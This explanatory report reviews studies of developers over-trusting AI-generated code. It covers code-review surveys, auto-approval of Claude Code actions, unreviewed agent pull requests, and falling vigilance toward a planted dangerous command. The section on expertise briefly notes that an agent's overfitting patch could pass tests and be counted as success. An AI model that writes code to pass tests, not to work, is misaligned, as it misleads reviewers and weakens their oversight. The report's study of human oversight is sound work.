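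METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than its figures indicate.

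The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

The missing tasks matter for over-trust as well as for speed. The follow-up may have left out much of the work in which a developer could most easily miss a fault, because a developer who gives an agent a 20-hour job has far more unfamiliar code to check than one who accepts a few suggested lines. Neither experiment included planted errors in the AI's output or a count of the errors that developers missed.

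### Code that other developers have to extend

When a reviewer misses a problem, another developer may have to deal with it months later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to extend. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. Some first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to new participants, who developed them further without AI.

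The new participants took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the original author had used AI. The differences were not significant, and a further analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was small at most. The researchers measured quality mainly with CodeHealth, an automatic score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has features known to make it hard to understand. Among the original authors, those who used AI finished in about 31% less time at the median.

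The result is mildly reassuring about how professionals use AI, but it is weak evidence about over-trust, because code can be tidy and easy to extend but still wrong. For example, the faulty check in plexus-utils compared two paths letter by letter. Another developer could easily have built on it, and attackers could still have got round it. Borg and colleagues also collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents became common. Assistants then mostly completed lines and answered questions, so developers had smaller pieces of AI code to check.

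### Code review under pressure

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied code review with current tools at a large software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed another 2,590 people in July and August 2026. The survey respondents had a median of ten years' professional experience. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those unhappy with code review may have been more likely to answer.

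The table shows how often reviewers encountered certain problems, and whether those problems became more or less common after developers began writing code with AI. Fewer people answered the questions about change than the questions about frequency.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
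| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Subtly incorrect code | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions of changes now more often give reviewers the context they need, perhaps because AI writes many of them. The other answers suggest that reviewers have less time for each change and get less help from its author. The figure for subtly incorrect code includes only errors that reviewers noticed or learned about later, so it leaves out any they never discovered.

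Some of experienced reviewers' shortcuts have also become less reliable. One interviewee used to review less strictly when the author had a record of writing code that worked, but said every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. This fits the argument that habits formed on human code work poorly on AI code, although this reviewer had noticed the problem and become more careful.

In the survey, 71% also said that they now focus more on higher-level concerns when reviewing code, such as a program's design and purpose. That may be sensible if AI tools catch the small mistakes. But many security faults are details, such as a weak hash function or a file path that the program fails to resolve, and a reviewer who concentrates on design could easily miss them.

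Most respondents (82%) had used AI to help them review code. Among those asked about these tools, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The question was about AI that reviews code, not AI-written patches, so the worry is mainly about errors of omission. It seems justified, because 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

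Developers had found ways to reduce most of the other problems with AI review, such as giving the tools team-specific instructions or running several AI reviewers on the same change. But they offered no strategy against over-reliance. The survey's list of strategies came from the interviews, so respondents who had their own effective method could have reported it only under "other".

A reviewer who worries about over-relying on AI does not necessarily over-trust it, and the worry may prompt a second look. Reviewers who never worry could miss the most errors. In the survey, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but the survey did not test whether it had.

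### What an incident can show

One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-generated fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way people view mail "like 99% of the time". The team realised this only after someone had checked the fix in to the shared code.

An account like this supports the claim that wrong AI patches can get past professional teams, but it does not show how often they do. Ten such incidents could mean that reviewers missed half of 20 faulty changes or 1% of 1,000. People also tend to remember and report the faults that reviewers miss more than the ones they catch. An incident also does not show that anyone trusted the AI more than they would have trusted a colleague.

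Incident counts, even across many companies, don't show whether reviewers are missing a larger share of faults. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers gained from AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Incidents may have risen because reviewers missed a larger share of faults, or because they missed the same share of a larger number.

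### How often developers let agents act unreviewed

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before each action, such as running a command or editing a file. Users can also let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

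The more practised users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but the data do not measure how many mistakes they noticed.

Experience here means practice with Claude Code, so a student could have more of it than a senior engineer. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. If so, the most practised users would look more trusting even if nobody's trust had grown.

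Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at expertise in the task itself. An AI model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. A typical request from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts therefore had about five times as much text to check per request.

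Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Sessions with novices ended in what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for intermediate or more expert users. Working in software made only a small difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. This fits the earlier findings that years in industry don't predict skill well.

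These figures are weak evidence about whether expertise helps people detect errors, though they seem to favour the view that it protects them. The model rated people's expertise partly on what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so careful reviewers would have tended to count as experts whatever their background. Passing tests could also count as evidence of success, so a session that ended with an overfitting patch might have been rated successful.

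Developers who let an agent act without approval may still read its code afterwards. Russo (2026), an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, gives an example in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*. Russo usually first sees an agent's code in a pull request, but then reads the changes as normal and checks that they work.

Human review of AI agents' code seems to have become more common on GitHub. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, which had stayed at about 14%.

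But the reviewer was often the person who had asked for the code. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who ran the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The researchers also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they handled more agent-written changes. A project can therefore review a larger share of its AI code while each review becomes more superficial.

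### Why old error rates do not carry over

The number of wrong answers that get past reviewers depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how often reviewers miss it:

wrong answers accepted = answers × share wrong × share of wrong answers missed

In Kabir and colleagues' study, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, and participants missed 39% of the wrong answers they saw. At those rates, about 20 of every 100 answers would be wrong and go unnoticed. If a newer model gave five wrong answers in 100 and reviewers still missed 39% of them, about two would go unnoticed.

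The real error rate depends heavily on the task. Even the best agents in Shen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark failed to solve more than 40% of its vulnerabilities, which the researchers chose for their difficulty. An employer would need an error rate for its own kind of work, where the share of errors that reviewers miss may also differ from 39%.

One reason is that better models probably stop making obvious mistakes first. Suppose 40 of the 52 original errors were easy to see and reviewers missed a quarter of them, while the other 12 were hard to see and reviewers missed 85%. They would miss about 20 in total, or 39%. If a newer model made none of the easy errors and five of the hard ones, the same reviewers, just as careful as before, would miss 85% of its errors. Even so, only about four in every 100 answers would be wrong and get through, instead of 20.

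Greater volume could cancel out that improvement. If developers used the newer model to produce eight times as much, they would get 800 answers instead of 100. Forty would be wrong, and at a miss rate of 85%, about 34 would get through. The project would take in more errors in total than before, even though each answer would be much more reliable.

### Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

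Reviewers may also change their behaviour when a tool is usually right. Anna, the invented reviewer, rejects 60% of wrong patches and 10% of correct ones. If half of the patches are wrong, most of her objections are justified. But if only five in 100 are wrong, she rejects three wrong patches and nine or ten correct ones, so about three quarters of her objections are mistaken, and her colleagues will probably point this out.

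Suppose she becomes more lenient in response and rejects only 1% of correct patches. If her d′ stays at about 1.53, she will catch only about 21% of wrong ones. The table compares her two standards for 100 patches, five of which are wrong.

| Anna's standard | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Lenient | 3.9 | 1 | 4.9 |

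When the reviewer becomes lenient, she makes fewer mistakes overall but lets through nearly twice as many faults. On these figures, the strict standard is better if a missed fault does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected patch, which is likely for code that protects passwords or payments.

Psychologists have found this kind of shift in visual search, such as searching for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Reviewing a patch takes longer and involves more reasoning than scanning an image, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in code review.

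An experiment with a coding agent hints that something similar could happen there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study of 1,053 paid testers who weren't told what it was measuring. In each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

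Boredom, tiredness or habit could explain the decline, rather than the rarity of dangerous commands. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through them fastest. Every tester saw just one dangerous command, so the results can't be compared with those of people who saw them often. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects, and they judged single commands, not patches. Anthropic published the results to promote an automatic check that replaces these requests.

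In the company's usage data, Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's requests to act but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed before starting work. Plans may need correcting more often, or users may find a plan easier to judge than a command in the middle of a long job. The high approval rate for actions is not in itself evidence of over-trust, because most of the commands were probably safe.

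Researchers could test whether rare errors are harder to catch in code by giving developers the same wrong patches mixed with different numbers of correct ones. Including experienced and less experienced developers would show whether experience changes the effect. Experience could plausibly weaken the effect, because experienced developers may know which parts of a program to check closely however reliable the tool has been, or strengthen it, because those who use a good tool every day will have seen it be right far more often.
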